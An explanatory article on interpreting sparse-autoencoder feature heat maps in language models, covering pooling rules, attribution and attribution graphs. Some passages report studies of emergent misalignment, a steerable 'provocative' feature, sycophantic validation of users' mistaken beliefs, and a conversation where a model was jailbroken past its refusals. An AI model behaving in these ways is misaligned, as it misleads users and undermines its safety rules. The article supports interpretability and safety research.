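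They also trained a nested SAE, which is meant to do both jobs. It has the usual 32,768 features, but the first half, the inner features, must also be able to rebuild the average of the turn on their own:

L = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂ᵢₙₙₑᵣ‖²

The first term is the ordinary error on each token, computed with all the features. The second is the error on the average, computed with only the inner features and weighted by α. With α at 1, the error was 16.7% on tokens and 11.6% on averages, so the nested SAE loses little accuracy on tokens and somewhat more on averages.

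A simpler design with two separate SAEs, one for the average and one for each token's vector after subtracting that average, did worse on tokens, at 21.2%. It also makes it impossible to trace effects from one set of features to the other. Ablating a turn-level feature shifts all the vectors in the turn by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes that shift, so the second SAE's input stays the same.

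### An example with a wrong answer

A user asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95. The correct answer is 88. Der and colleagues compared the features that each SAE found in this response. For the ordinary SAE, they used the 128 features with the highest sums. Claude had labelled each feature from the 25 examples that activated it most strongly.

The turn-averaged SAE's features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and one for confidently stating incorrect mathematical facts. The nested SAE also had a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles. The ordinary SAE's features covered digits, place values and arithmetic, but not errors.

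The bright cell is evidence that the response resembles a kind that is usually wrong, but not yet that the model detected its own mistake. The strongest examples for the puzzle feature include a response that wrongly gives 4449 as the highest number below 5555 without a 5, and another that wrongly gives 99 as the highest below 100 without a 9. Language models of this size often fail at such puzzles, so a feature for the puzzle itself would have much the same examples as a feature for wrong answers to it. Running the SAE on a response that gives 88, the correct answer to the second puzzle, would help to distinguish the two.

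In a longer response, an outline for a blog post about car safety, the turn-averaged features covered the Roman-numeral structure, the automotive subject and the safety regulations. The ordinary SAE also found the outline structure, but its other features were mostly generic, such as one for the word "design". The turn-averaged SAE also worked on documents of up to 30,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of its average training example. For a paper on drawing grass in 3D scenes, it found features for computer graphics that the ordinary SAE missed. Der and colleagues chose all of these cases by hand for their contrast, so they don't show how common the difference is.

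### Recognising a text or describing it

For a broader comparison, they took 2,000 new turns and made five lists of feature labels for each: one from the turn-averaged SAE, and two each from the ordinary and nested SAEs, one with sum pooling and one with maximum pooling. The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the first test, which measures discrimination, the judge saw one list of labels and ten texts, and had to pick the text the list belonged to. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

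The other tests measured coverage, or how completely a list describes a turn. Claude first summarised each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone, structure, audience level and expressed certainty. The judge then compared two lists at a time and chose the more complete one. In a separate test, it ranked all five lists from best to worst. The last measure used an embedding model instead of a judge. The model turned the labels and summary fields into vectors, with texts of similar meaning close together, and the measure was how close the three nearest labels were to each field.

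| List of features | Right text out of ten | Pairwise comparisons won | Average rank (1 is best) | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary SAE, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Ordinary SAE, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

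Maximum pooling was best for recognising a text, and turn-averaging was best for describing one. This difference makes sense because a text usually differs from the nine others in some detail. If a list includes a feature for an unusual word, the judge can identify the text by finding that word. But the same detail helps with hardly any of the 24 fields, most of which concern the response as a whole. Turn-averaging removes such details and leaves broader labels like "enthusiastic explanations of technical topics", which could fit several of the ten texts.

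The 87.9% figure is an average over four alternatives, including the very weak nested list with maximum pooling. Turn-averaged features won 79.7% of comparisons against just the ordinary SAE with maximum pooling. It is less clear whether the sum or the maximum describes a turn better. The maximum won more pairwise comparisons, but the sum did better on the other two measures, and Der and colleagues also preferred it after reading the lists.

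The judge is the weakest part of this evidence. The researchers checked four judge setups. With the one used in the main tests, turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons. When the researchers started the judge's reply for it, a common way of getting answers in a fixed format, the figure fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, the figure was 82.7% with this technique and 62.7% without it. Three of the four setups favour turn-averaging, but by very different margins. In their shorter account, Der and colleagues report a 77% preference for turn-averaged over per-token features.

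The comparison also depends on the choice of summary fields. Claude wrote the summaries under instructions not to quote or paraphrase the text, so they can include few of the details that per-token features capture. Claude also saw whole turns when labelling turn-averaged features but individual marked tokens when labelling the others, so some of the advantage may come from the labels rather than the features. The similarity measure does not use the judge, but it still depends on these labels and summaries.

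Ordinary features do much better when researchers already know what they are looking for. Using the contrastive method, Der and colleagues prompted the model to flatter the user and then to do the opposite, and ranked features by the ratio of their average activations. Both SAEs produced relevant features, with the turn-averaged SAE giving one for compliments and praise and the ordinary SAE giving one for encouraging and validating phrases. The ordinary SAE's ten highest-ranked features also included one for exclamation marks.

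In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a different model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and on ordinary text instead of chats. They trained a Mean-Chunk SAE on the average vectors of passages of 32 to 512 tokens and compared it with an ordinary SAE. They drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and gave a judge model ten passages that strongly activated each feature, without labels or the name of the method. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of the ordinary SAE's. This result is harder to attribute to the labels, because the judge read the passages themselves.

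They also looked for features that respond to backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another. The word "wait" often marks this, but it also appears in "Please wait by the entrance". When the researchers removed such cue words but kept the change of plan, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. With the cue words in place, one of the token-level SAEs had the best overall detection rate across five kinds of reasoning. Token-level features can therefore be good at finding reasoning that uses the expected words but miss it when the words change.

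### When only the peaks count

Averaging works less well for detecting whether a concept occurs anywhere in a text, because the concept may take up only a few words. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, using texts and images where people had marked the exact regions that show each concept. Most of their experiments used concept vectors, which are directions that, unlike SAE features, are fitted to labelled examples of a concept such as joy.

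The activations of these concept vectors were very noisy. In one set of images, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside a marked region had higher activations than 98% of unrelated tokens. Yet most images with the concept had at least one such token, which the researchers call a SuperActivator. Their detector reports the concept if the maximum activation over all tokens exceeds a threshold.

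The detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls when a method misses cases or raises false alarms. For emotions in online comments, F1 reached 0.45 with the maximum, 0.28 with the mean and 0.21 with the last token. Across all the datasets, the maximum beat the best alternative by up to 0.14. It usually worked best when the threshold kept only the top 5–10% of activations inside the marked regions. A lower threshold found more of the relevant tokens but also too many unrelated ones.

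Goldberg and colleagues trace the peaks to attention. They consider an idealised attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, that looks for a concept direction and writes the same direction back. If two tokens differ in their activation by Δ, the difference after the next layer is:

Δ′ = (1 + λγV)Δ

Here γ and λ measure how strongly the head reads and writes the concept, and V measures how much the activations vary among the tokens the head attends to. All three are positive, so every gap grows. If a few tokens are already far above the rest, the gaps among the highest grow fastest. With enough layers the highest tokens would become nearly equal again, but real models have too few layers for that.

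SAE features were the one exception in the study, so the advice, which the research blog DebugML sums up as "Ignore the bulk, only trust the tail," should not be applied directly to feature heat maps. With SAEs for a Gemma model, the maximum scored 0.389 on the emotions and the mean 0.386. On student essays the scores were 0.428 and 0.417, and on a third set of texts both were 0.631. Changing how many of the highest activations counted made little difference either. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that training for sparsity has already removed many weak activations and reduced the contrast between moderate and strong ones. A pale cell in a feature heat map may therefore deserve more attention than a weak activation of a concept vector, if the feature's label also holds at low activations.

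Maximum pooling can also do worse than averaging. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used the internal vectors of language models to detect false statements in their answers. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when the raw vectors were pooled, but better in all twelve when a small network first turned each token's vector into learned features. These were not SAE features, but the result suggests that the best pooling rule can depend on the kind of internal number being pooled.

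### Turning texts into lists of features

Maximum pooling can also turn an entire text into an embedding, a list of numbers that computers can use to compare, group or search texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's SAE for that model, and kept each feature's maximum activation over the tokens. Each number in the resulting embedding belongs to a labelled feature, whereas the individual numbers in most embeddings have no clear meaning.

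One use is to compare two collections of texts. For each feature, the method calculates the share of texts in each collection that activate it, then subtracts one share from the other. Another language model condenses the largest differences into hypotheses, and a judge model checks each hypothesis against the texts. In a test on ten AI models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts, the method showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than the other nine. The method used 3.5 million tokens in comparisons of this kind, against more than 25 million for methods in which a language model read the responses directly and described the differences.

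The method can also find unexpected combinations of traits. Jiang and colleagues hid ten invented texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten, for example, were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others explained the rules of baseball in slang. The SAE features revealed these pairings. The researchers also had a language model read the whole collection in ten different shuffled orders, and it found the pairings in only some of them.

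In these experiments, Llama processes texts that other models wrote. A high value for a feature in one of Grok-4's responses means that Llama's internal vectors contained that feature while it processed the text. The value can reveal a habit in Grok-4's writing, but not what happened inside Grok-4. The same limit applies to any heat map made with a model other than the one that wrote the response.

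### Choosing a rule

The maximum is useful for checking whether something occurs at all, such as a threat, a false claim or a switch of language. Anthropic has used maximum activations to flag transcripts for closer reading. But a single misleading token can produce a high score, so it helps to check which token produced it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also warns that the maximum is sensitive to outliers. In its tests on raw vectors, the maximum worked best for finding social and governance topics in text, and the last token worked best for environmental topics.

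The sum suits questions about what recurs throughout a response, because it counts repetition. *Latent Terms* (2026), which builds a search engine from SAE features, found that the sum gave slightly but consistently better results than the maximum, probably because the maximum discards all of a feature's weaker activations. *CASPER* (2025), a search system for scientific papers, uses the maximum for individual words, where one strong match is enough, and the sum for research concepts, which tend to matter throughout a paper. The average is better for comparing responses of different lengths, since longer responses have higher sums.

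A turn-averaged SAE is best suited to tone, style and other properties of a whole turn. If none exists for the model, summing each ordinary SAE feature over the turn is a reasonable substitute, after removing features that are active almost everywhere.

These scores are not suited to explaining a particular word, because pooling discards the order of the tokens. To find out why the model wrote "1937", a reader has to return to the separate tokens and estimate each feature's effect on that choice.

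## Estimating which features affected the answer

A feature can be strongly active at "in" without affecting the choice of "1937". Its effect depends on what the later layers compute from it. They may not use its direction at all, or may use it in a way that makes every year more likely, including the wrong ones.

In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that relates activations to answers across many prompts had selected 39 features for this kind of question. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero raised the probability only to 35.3%. Doing the same to the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the model's vectors only a quarter as much. The lower-ranked feature had been lowering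 the probability of the correct answer, an effect that could not be seen from its activation.

### Removing a feature and rerunning the model

Ablation measures a feature's effect exactly. In the rerun, the model doesn't write a new response. It processes the original one, and the researcher compares the probability of that response with and without the feature:

effect = log p(response) − log p(response with the feature removed)

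The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log probability of the response is a sum with one term per token. An effect of 1 means removing the feature divides the probability of the response by about 2.7. A negative effect means the feature made the response less likely.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used this kind of test on GPT-2, ablating the features at a token one by one and recording the change in every logit, the raw score the model gives each possible next token. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the researchers subtracted the median change. By their measure, ablating a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the logits. Ablating a single entry of the residual stream affected about 60%, so the features' effects were much more specific.

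When one feature is suppressed, another may produce the same behaviour and hide the first feature's effect. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024), Goodfire's account of its chat interface, describes "echo" features, which are active on similar inputs. Strengthening one was normally enough to bring out a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often required suppressing several. McGrath suspects self-repair, in which later layers restore what a single ablation removes.

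The main obstacle is the number of model runs required. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses an SAE with two million features for a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. Testing each feature once on one response would take two million runs, or more than five hours at 100 runs a second. Testing each feature separately at every token would multiply that by the number of tokens. Skipping inactive features would greatly reduce the number of runs, but each of the 64,000 filled cells in a 500-token map would still need its own.

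### Replacing the reruns with a slope

Attribution avoids the reruns by assuming that the effect of a feature is proportional to its activation. Let F(f) be the log-probability of the response when the feature has activation f at one token, and let b be the baseline, the value that counts as "removed". The first-order Taylor expansion, which extends a curve along its slope at one point, gives:

F(b) ≈ F(f) + F′(f) × (b − f)

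Rearranging gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

F(f) − F(b) ≈ F′(f) × (f − b)

The slope F′(f) doesn't need a separate run for each feature. Raising feature i by one unit adds its direction dᵢ to the model's vector, so the slope is the dot product of dᵢ with g, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that vector. The attribution of feature i at one token is therefore:

attributionᵢ = (g · dᵢ) × (fᵢ − bᵢ)

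One forward pass computes the probability of the response, and one backward pass, the procedure also used to compute gradients in training, computes g at every token. Each feature then requires only a dot product and a multiplication. If the baseline comes from a second prompt, the model must process that prompt too, so the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes.

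In the toy map, the model chose "1937" from the vector at "in". The bridges feature had an activation of 2 there and the years feature an activation of 1. Suppose that the gradients of log p("1937") along the two directions are 0.5 and 1.5, and that the baseline is zero. The attributions are then:

bridges and landmarks: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

four-digit years: 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

Removing the years feature at "in" should divide the probability of "1937" by about 4.5, and removing the bridges feature should divide it by about 2.7. But the cell for the years feature at "in" was almost invisible in the rescaled activation map. The bright cell at "1937", with a value of 9, can't affect the probability of "1937" because it comes after the model has predicted that token.

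Earlier tokens can contribute through attention. With invented gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 for bridges at "It" and "opened", the attribution map for the choice of "1937" looks like this:

| Feature | It | opened | in | 1937 | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges and landmarks | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| four-digit years | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| sentence endings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

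The years feature has the brightest cell, but the bridges feature has the higher total because it was active on three tokens. A full map would also have columns for the question, where "Golden Gate Bridge" probably matters more than anything in the response. Even a full map would explain only this one token, and explaining the choice of "opened" would require another map with different gradients.

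The gradient alone measures how sensitive the answer is to a feature, whether or not the feature was active. For example, a feature for the 1930s might have a gradient of 3 but an activation of zero at "in". Switching it on would make "1937" much more likely, so it is a good candidate for steering. But its attribution is zero, because it was off and did nothing to produce the year.

### What counts as removed

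Zero is the obvious baseline for an SAE feature, since most features are off at most tokens. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses zero when there is only one text. When there are two matched texts, it uses the feature's activation in the second text as the baseline. Suppose the second text is about the Empire State Building, which opened in 1931, and the years feature again has an activation of 1 at "in". The difference f − b is then zero, and so is the attribution. The feature helps explain why the model wrote a year, but this comparison estimates only which features made the two answers differ.

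Another option is the feature's average activation over many texts. The choice hardly matters for rare features, whose average is close to zero, but it matters more for common ones. Suppose the sentence-endings feature averages 0.5, is off at "in", and has a gradient of −0.4 there, because predicting a full stop makes a year less likely. Its cell is blank with a baseline of zero, but with the average as the baseline its attribution is (0 − 0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.2, because the model was predicting the end of the sentence less strongly than usual. A cell in such a map can therefore be coloured even if its feature wasn't active.

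### When the slope misleads

Suppose that "1937" and "1936" are the only possible answers and that each unit of a feature raises the logit of "1937" by 3. When the feature is at 2, the logit of "1937" is 6 higher than that of "1936", which gives "1937" a probability of 99.8%. A small change in the feature would barely affect that probability, so the slope of the log-probability is only 0.0074 and the attribution is 0.015. But removing the feature would leave both years at 50%, an effect of 0.69, which is almost 50 times the estimate.

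This problem is called saturation. One fix is integrated gradients, which measures the slope at several points between the baseline and the real activation and multiplies the average slope by f − b. In the example, two evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.58, four give 0.67 and ten give the correct 0.69. Each extra point requires another forward and backward pass.

Comparing logits would also fix this example. The lead of "1937" over "1936" is exactly three times the activation, so its slope is constant and attribution correctly estimates the effect on the lead as 6. But comparing logits would not fix saturation inside the model. If an attention head gives a token a very small weight α, the underlying score must rise by about ln(1/α) before the weight becomes large, or 4.6 for a weight of 1%, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). The slope measured before that rise is almost no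 guide to the weight after it.

How much this matters depends on the size of the part that researchers remove. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the estimate on attention heads. For the five most important heads in GPT-2 on a task about choosing the right name, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects, and integrated gradients with ten points cut it to 3%. On factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the same method only reduced the error from 52% to 41%. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the edited part. They estimate that running integrated gradients separately for every head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with eight billion parameters.

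Their own correction adds a term for the curvature of F, which takes one more backward pass. It usually helped, but on one task in Pythia-410M, a small open model, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

For SAE features, the plain estimate did much better. Zhang and Wang compared it with exact reruns for about 5,000 features at two layers of GPT-2, and the correlation was above 0.999. Removing one feature among many is usually a much smaller change than altering a whole attention head, so a straight line probably fits the effect better. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.987 between the size of the attribution and the size of the measured effect in 303 ablations of SAE features in Pythia-410M. A feature's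 activation also had a correlation of 0.896 with the overall change in the model's next-token probabilities when the feature was ablated. But the overall change doesn't show which tokens became more likely, and a reader of the map wants to know the effect on one particular token.

Guo and colleagues found that, in four models, attribution correctly predicted whether the answer's probability would rise or fall in 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that changed it. Predictions from the statistical relation between activations and answers were right in only 17–35% of them. The comparison somewhat favors attribution, because the statistical method used only the last token of the prompt. It predicted no change for features that were inactive there, and these predictions counted as misses.

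They also found that the estimate becomes unreliable when steering is strong. When they added as much of a feature as its highest activation in their test prompts, attribution still predicted the effect fairly well. At five times that amount, it was wrong by more than half for most of the features that the statistical method had selected. Sums of attributions can also be wrong. On a prompt about the language of Italy, the summed estimates for two sets of ten features implied that removing either set would make "Italian" more likely, but removing either one made it less likely.

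Exact reruns can check individual features and also improve the other estimates. For GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error, and that the errors were consistent enough to correct with a few exact runs.

### From one token to a whole response

To estimate which features affected a single token, McGrath recommends using the token's logit minus the average of all the logits. A feature can raise a token's log-probability by promoting that token or by suppressing its competitors, and McGrath found the mixture confusing to interpret. Subtracting the average logit removes the effect of features that raise every token's logit equally.

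For a whole response, the natural quantity to use is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, but most of this sum has little to do with what a reader wants to explain. Features for English, polite answers and grammatical sentences make the response more likely, and they would do the same for almost any other response.

A contrast between two completions of the same prompt removes much of this. The researcher takes a completion C that shows the behaviour of interest and a completion C′ that doesn't, and computes attributions for log p(C) − log p(C′). If the completions are "It opened in 1937." and "It opened in 1936.", the terms for "It", "opened" and "in" cancel exactly. For the two years, with invented gradients for "1936", the attributions at "in" are:

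| Feature | To "1937" | To "1936" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridges and landmarks | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| four-digit years | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 | 0.1 |

The order of the features has reversed. The years feature mattered more to the choice of "1937" over all other tokens, but it supports both years almost equally, whereas the bridges feature favours the correct year. Readers need to know which contrast a map uses, because a feature that is essential to both completions can be nearly blank on a map that compares them.

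### Removing the features that matter most

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution finds more influential features than activation does. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies each activation by its gradient, averages the result over the input tokens and keeps only the features with positive scores. They used the questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly in SQuAD, a set of questions with short answers taken from a passage of text. They then removed the highest-scoring features at layer 9 from every token and checked whether the model still gave the exact answer.

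| Features removed | Still correct, chosen by activation | Still correct, chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| about 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Shu and colleagues found that 80.5% of answers stayed correct after they removed one feature chosen by attribution, compared with 85.5% after they removed 20 chosen by activation. When they removed the features with the lowest scores, at least 98% of answers stayed correct under either method. This control matters because the experiment replaced the model's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, and that replacement alone could have caused errors.

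Activation and attribution selected very different features. Each example had about 103 active features, and only 18% of the top half by activation were also in the top half by attribution. Different questions about the same passage shared 90% of their top features by activation but only 50% by attribution, because activation mostly reflected the passage while attribution changed with the question. Activation maps of two answers about the same document are therefore likely to look alike, even if the answers have little in common.

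Attribution's advantage over activation also held in an SAE for Llama 3 8B Instruct and was larger in the later layers of the Gemma model. At layer 20, removing half the features left 74% of the answers correct when the features were selected by activation and 9% when they were selected by attribution. With attribution, the score for word overlap with the right answer was still 38%, so some answers counted as wrong had only changed in wording or lost a word and kept part of their content.

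Making the model give a different answer was much harder than disrupting the original one. Shu and colleagues replaced the original top features with those from another question about the same passage. With ten features chosen by attribution, the model gave the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases, compared with 4.6% for features chosen by activation. Replacing more features made the results worse, probably because the edits damaged the model's vectors too much. Attribution had found features that were necessary for the answers, but those features seldom held enough information to produce an answer on their own.

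### Looking for the causes of bad answers

OpenAI has used attribution on longer responses, with steering as a separate check. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the features that made a model misbehave. OpenAI's earlier method compared the model before and after the training that caused the problem, selected the features whose activations had changed most, and then steered with each one. Steering is slow because the model has to write many responses for each feature and another model has to grade them, so only the selected features were tested, and a cause outside that group would be missed.

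The new method needs only the misbehaving model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled pairs of completions to the same prompts, one bad and one acceptable, and scored each feature by the difference in its attributions. With L as the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the completion, their attribution for feature i at prompt token t is:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of L, aₜ is the model's vector and ā is the average vector over many prompts. The minus sign turns a fall in the loss into a positive score. The only change from the formula derived above is that the feature's activation is replaced by how far the whole vector points along the feature's direction, which ignores the SAE's encoder and activation rule. Almost every direction therefore gets a nonzero value, even if the SAE would have switched its feature off, for example because a TopK rule kept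 others. The average is a more sensible baseline here than zero because a typical vector may point partly along a direction even when the concept is absent.

The researchers averaged δ over all the tokens of the prompt and then over the pairs. This reduces noise from individual words and prompts, but it leaves one number per feature instead of a heat map row with a value for each token. Even without this averaging, the row would cover the tokens of the prompt, not the response. A feature's activation on a prompt token is the same whichever completion follows, so comparing those activations can't distinguish a good completion from a bad one. The difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients.

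The first model was trained on inaccurate health information and became misaligned much more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. From 35 pairs of completions, Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The output words closest to the directions of the top features included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". For comparison, they also selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

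They then subtracted each feature from the misaligned model to see whether its behaviour improved, and added it to the aligned model to see whether its behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the responses. In both tests, more of the features chosen by attribution had an effect, and their average effect was larger.

The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 pairs of completions and got the same result. The consistency is encouraging, but the two lists differed in more than the use of attribution or activation. The attribution list came from good and bad completions by one model, while the activation list came from two different models. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from the closer match between the completions.

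The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. Of all the features the researchers tested, it was also the most effective at making an aligned model misbehave, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. When the researchers steered with it, the model wrote aggressive and inflammatory text, and they named it the "provocative" feature. A label based only on the activating texts, such as "political commentary", would have given a reader of a heat map little reason to connect the feature with bad health advice or with flattering a user's mistaken beliefs.

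The steering results show that the feature can produce both kinds of behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it produced the original completions, because steering can push a feature well beyond its natural level, and strongly steering almost any model towards extreme language might make it behave badly. Subtracting a feature from the misaligned model tests more directly whether the bad behaviour depends on something already there. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also advise computing attributions on completions the model wrote itself. For text from another source, the method can still find features that make the text more likely, but those features did not produce it.

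## Tracing effects between features and checking the estimates

Even when the colours in a feature heat map show attribution, a reader can't tell whether one feature activated another or whether each affected the answer separately. In the toy example, the bridges feature raised the probability of "1937", perhaps directly or perhaps by strengthening a feature for the 1930s in a later layer. Its attribution could be the same in both cases, because the gradient adds up the effects along all routes from a feature to the output.

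### From a grid to a graph

An attribution graph separates these routes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one for a single output token on a single prompt. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each token and layer, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from feature s to a later feature t has the weight:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

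Here aₛ is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is how much feature t's raw score rises for each unit of s's activation. As in an attribution map, the activation is multiplied by a slope, but here the slope is the change in another feature's score instead of the change in the answer's probability.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder's features reproduce what the MLP blocks compute, whereas an SAE's features rewrite an existing vector. The researchers also hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. These two choices make a feature's raw score the sum of its incoming edges.

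Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The method first rescales the edges into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Suppose that a 1930s feature supplies 60% of the input to "1937", the bridges feature supplies 30% directly, and a reconstruction error supplies the rest. If the bridges feature also supplies 80% of the input to the 1930s feature, its influence is:

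0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78

The bridges feature therefore has more influence than the 1930s feature, at 0.60, although its direct edge is half as strong. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence. The default settings typically keep a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" to make the result readable.

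For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main paths to "basketball". One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, while the other ran from the name and promoted basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features, the score for "basketball" changed a lot and the other group of features changed much less, which supports the view that the paths are parallel. A heat map could have shown that both groups were active, but not that they worked independently.

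Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer, B, to features at the option labelled B, but left out the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when the answer depends on one feature having switched another off.

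### One node for each turn

A graph with a node for every feature at every token quickly grows too large to work with in a conversation. Der and colleagues shrink the graph by using their turn-averaged features, which each have one activation per message. With 128 active features at each of four layers, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000.

They trained new SAEs for layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 of the same Qwen model. This time the training data included the user's turns, because SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns had errors 1.5 to 3 times as large on the user's. The weight of an edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in a later layer is:

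W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) Σₜ α_A,ₜ (d_A · gₜ)

T_A is the turn in which A is active, |T_A| is its number of tokens, and α_A,ₜ is A's activation at token t. The gradient gₜ measures how B's average raw score over B's turn responds to a change in the model's vector at token t. The dot product of gₜ with A's direction d_A gives the slope for A. The formula multiplies activation by slope at each token and averages over the turn, so that a turn's length alone doesn't make its edges heavier.

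Suppose the source turn has four tokens with slopes of 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, so the mean slope is 0.15. A turn-averaged feature with an activation of 2 has that activation at every token, so its edge is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. An ordinary SAE feature with an activation of 8 at the second token and 0 elsewhere has an edge of 8 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.6.

### Two case studies

Der and colleagues first tested whether such a graph could identify the instruction behind a response. Claude wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and eight queries, each covered by one of the paragraphs. One paragraph, for example, was an instruction to give distressed users the number of a crisis line. For each query, the researchers calculated the relevant paragraph's share of the system prompt's attribution, and compared it with the same paragraph's share when the query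 was a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader.

| Query | Share under neutral request | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and maker | 20.2% | +1.8 |
| Feeling hopeless | 6.2% | +1.0 |
| Multiplying 347 by 28 | 6.2% | +0.8 |
| The coming election | 8.5% | +0.6 |
| The Olympics in August 2025 | 5.1% | +0.5 |
| A pasta recipe | 9.1% | +0.5 |
| A sonnet about the sea | 4.4% | +0.4 |
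| Fish near coral reefs | 13.8% | +0.3 |

These figures are for turn-averaged features. The ordinary and nested SAEs gave very similar figures, and the rises across all three ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of eight rises out of eight would be 1 in 256, so the graphs do seem to capture something about the relevant instruction.

However, the effect is too small to find the relevant paragraph without the comparison. On the multiplication query, the paragraph about mathematics reached 7.0% of the attribution, less than an equal share among the 12 paragraphs (8.3%). The paragraph about the model's identity had 20.2% even when nobody had asked about it. A reader who looked for the paragraph with the most attribution would often choose the wrong one. Deleting the relevant paragraph and running the model again would test more directly whether the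 response depended on it.

In the second case, a real conversation of 14 turns, the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, still too many to read, so the researchers traced the strongest edges back from the nonsense by hand.

One trace led to a layer 21 feature for repetitive or degenerate text. This feature received input from a layer 16 feature for jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The jailbreak feature led back to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The same method with an ordinary SAE found no jailbreak feature, and the edges led to features for chemical names and JSON, a data format.

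The first account is easier to believe, but partly because its labels form a story. With 110,000 edges, a person could probably assemble more than one plausible chain, and the odd-looking path through chemical names might also reflect something the model did. The chain is best treated as a hypothesis, which suppressing the jailbreak feature would test. If the chain is right, the repetition should then stop or become less likely.

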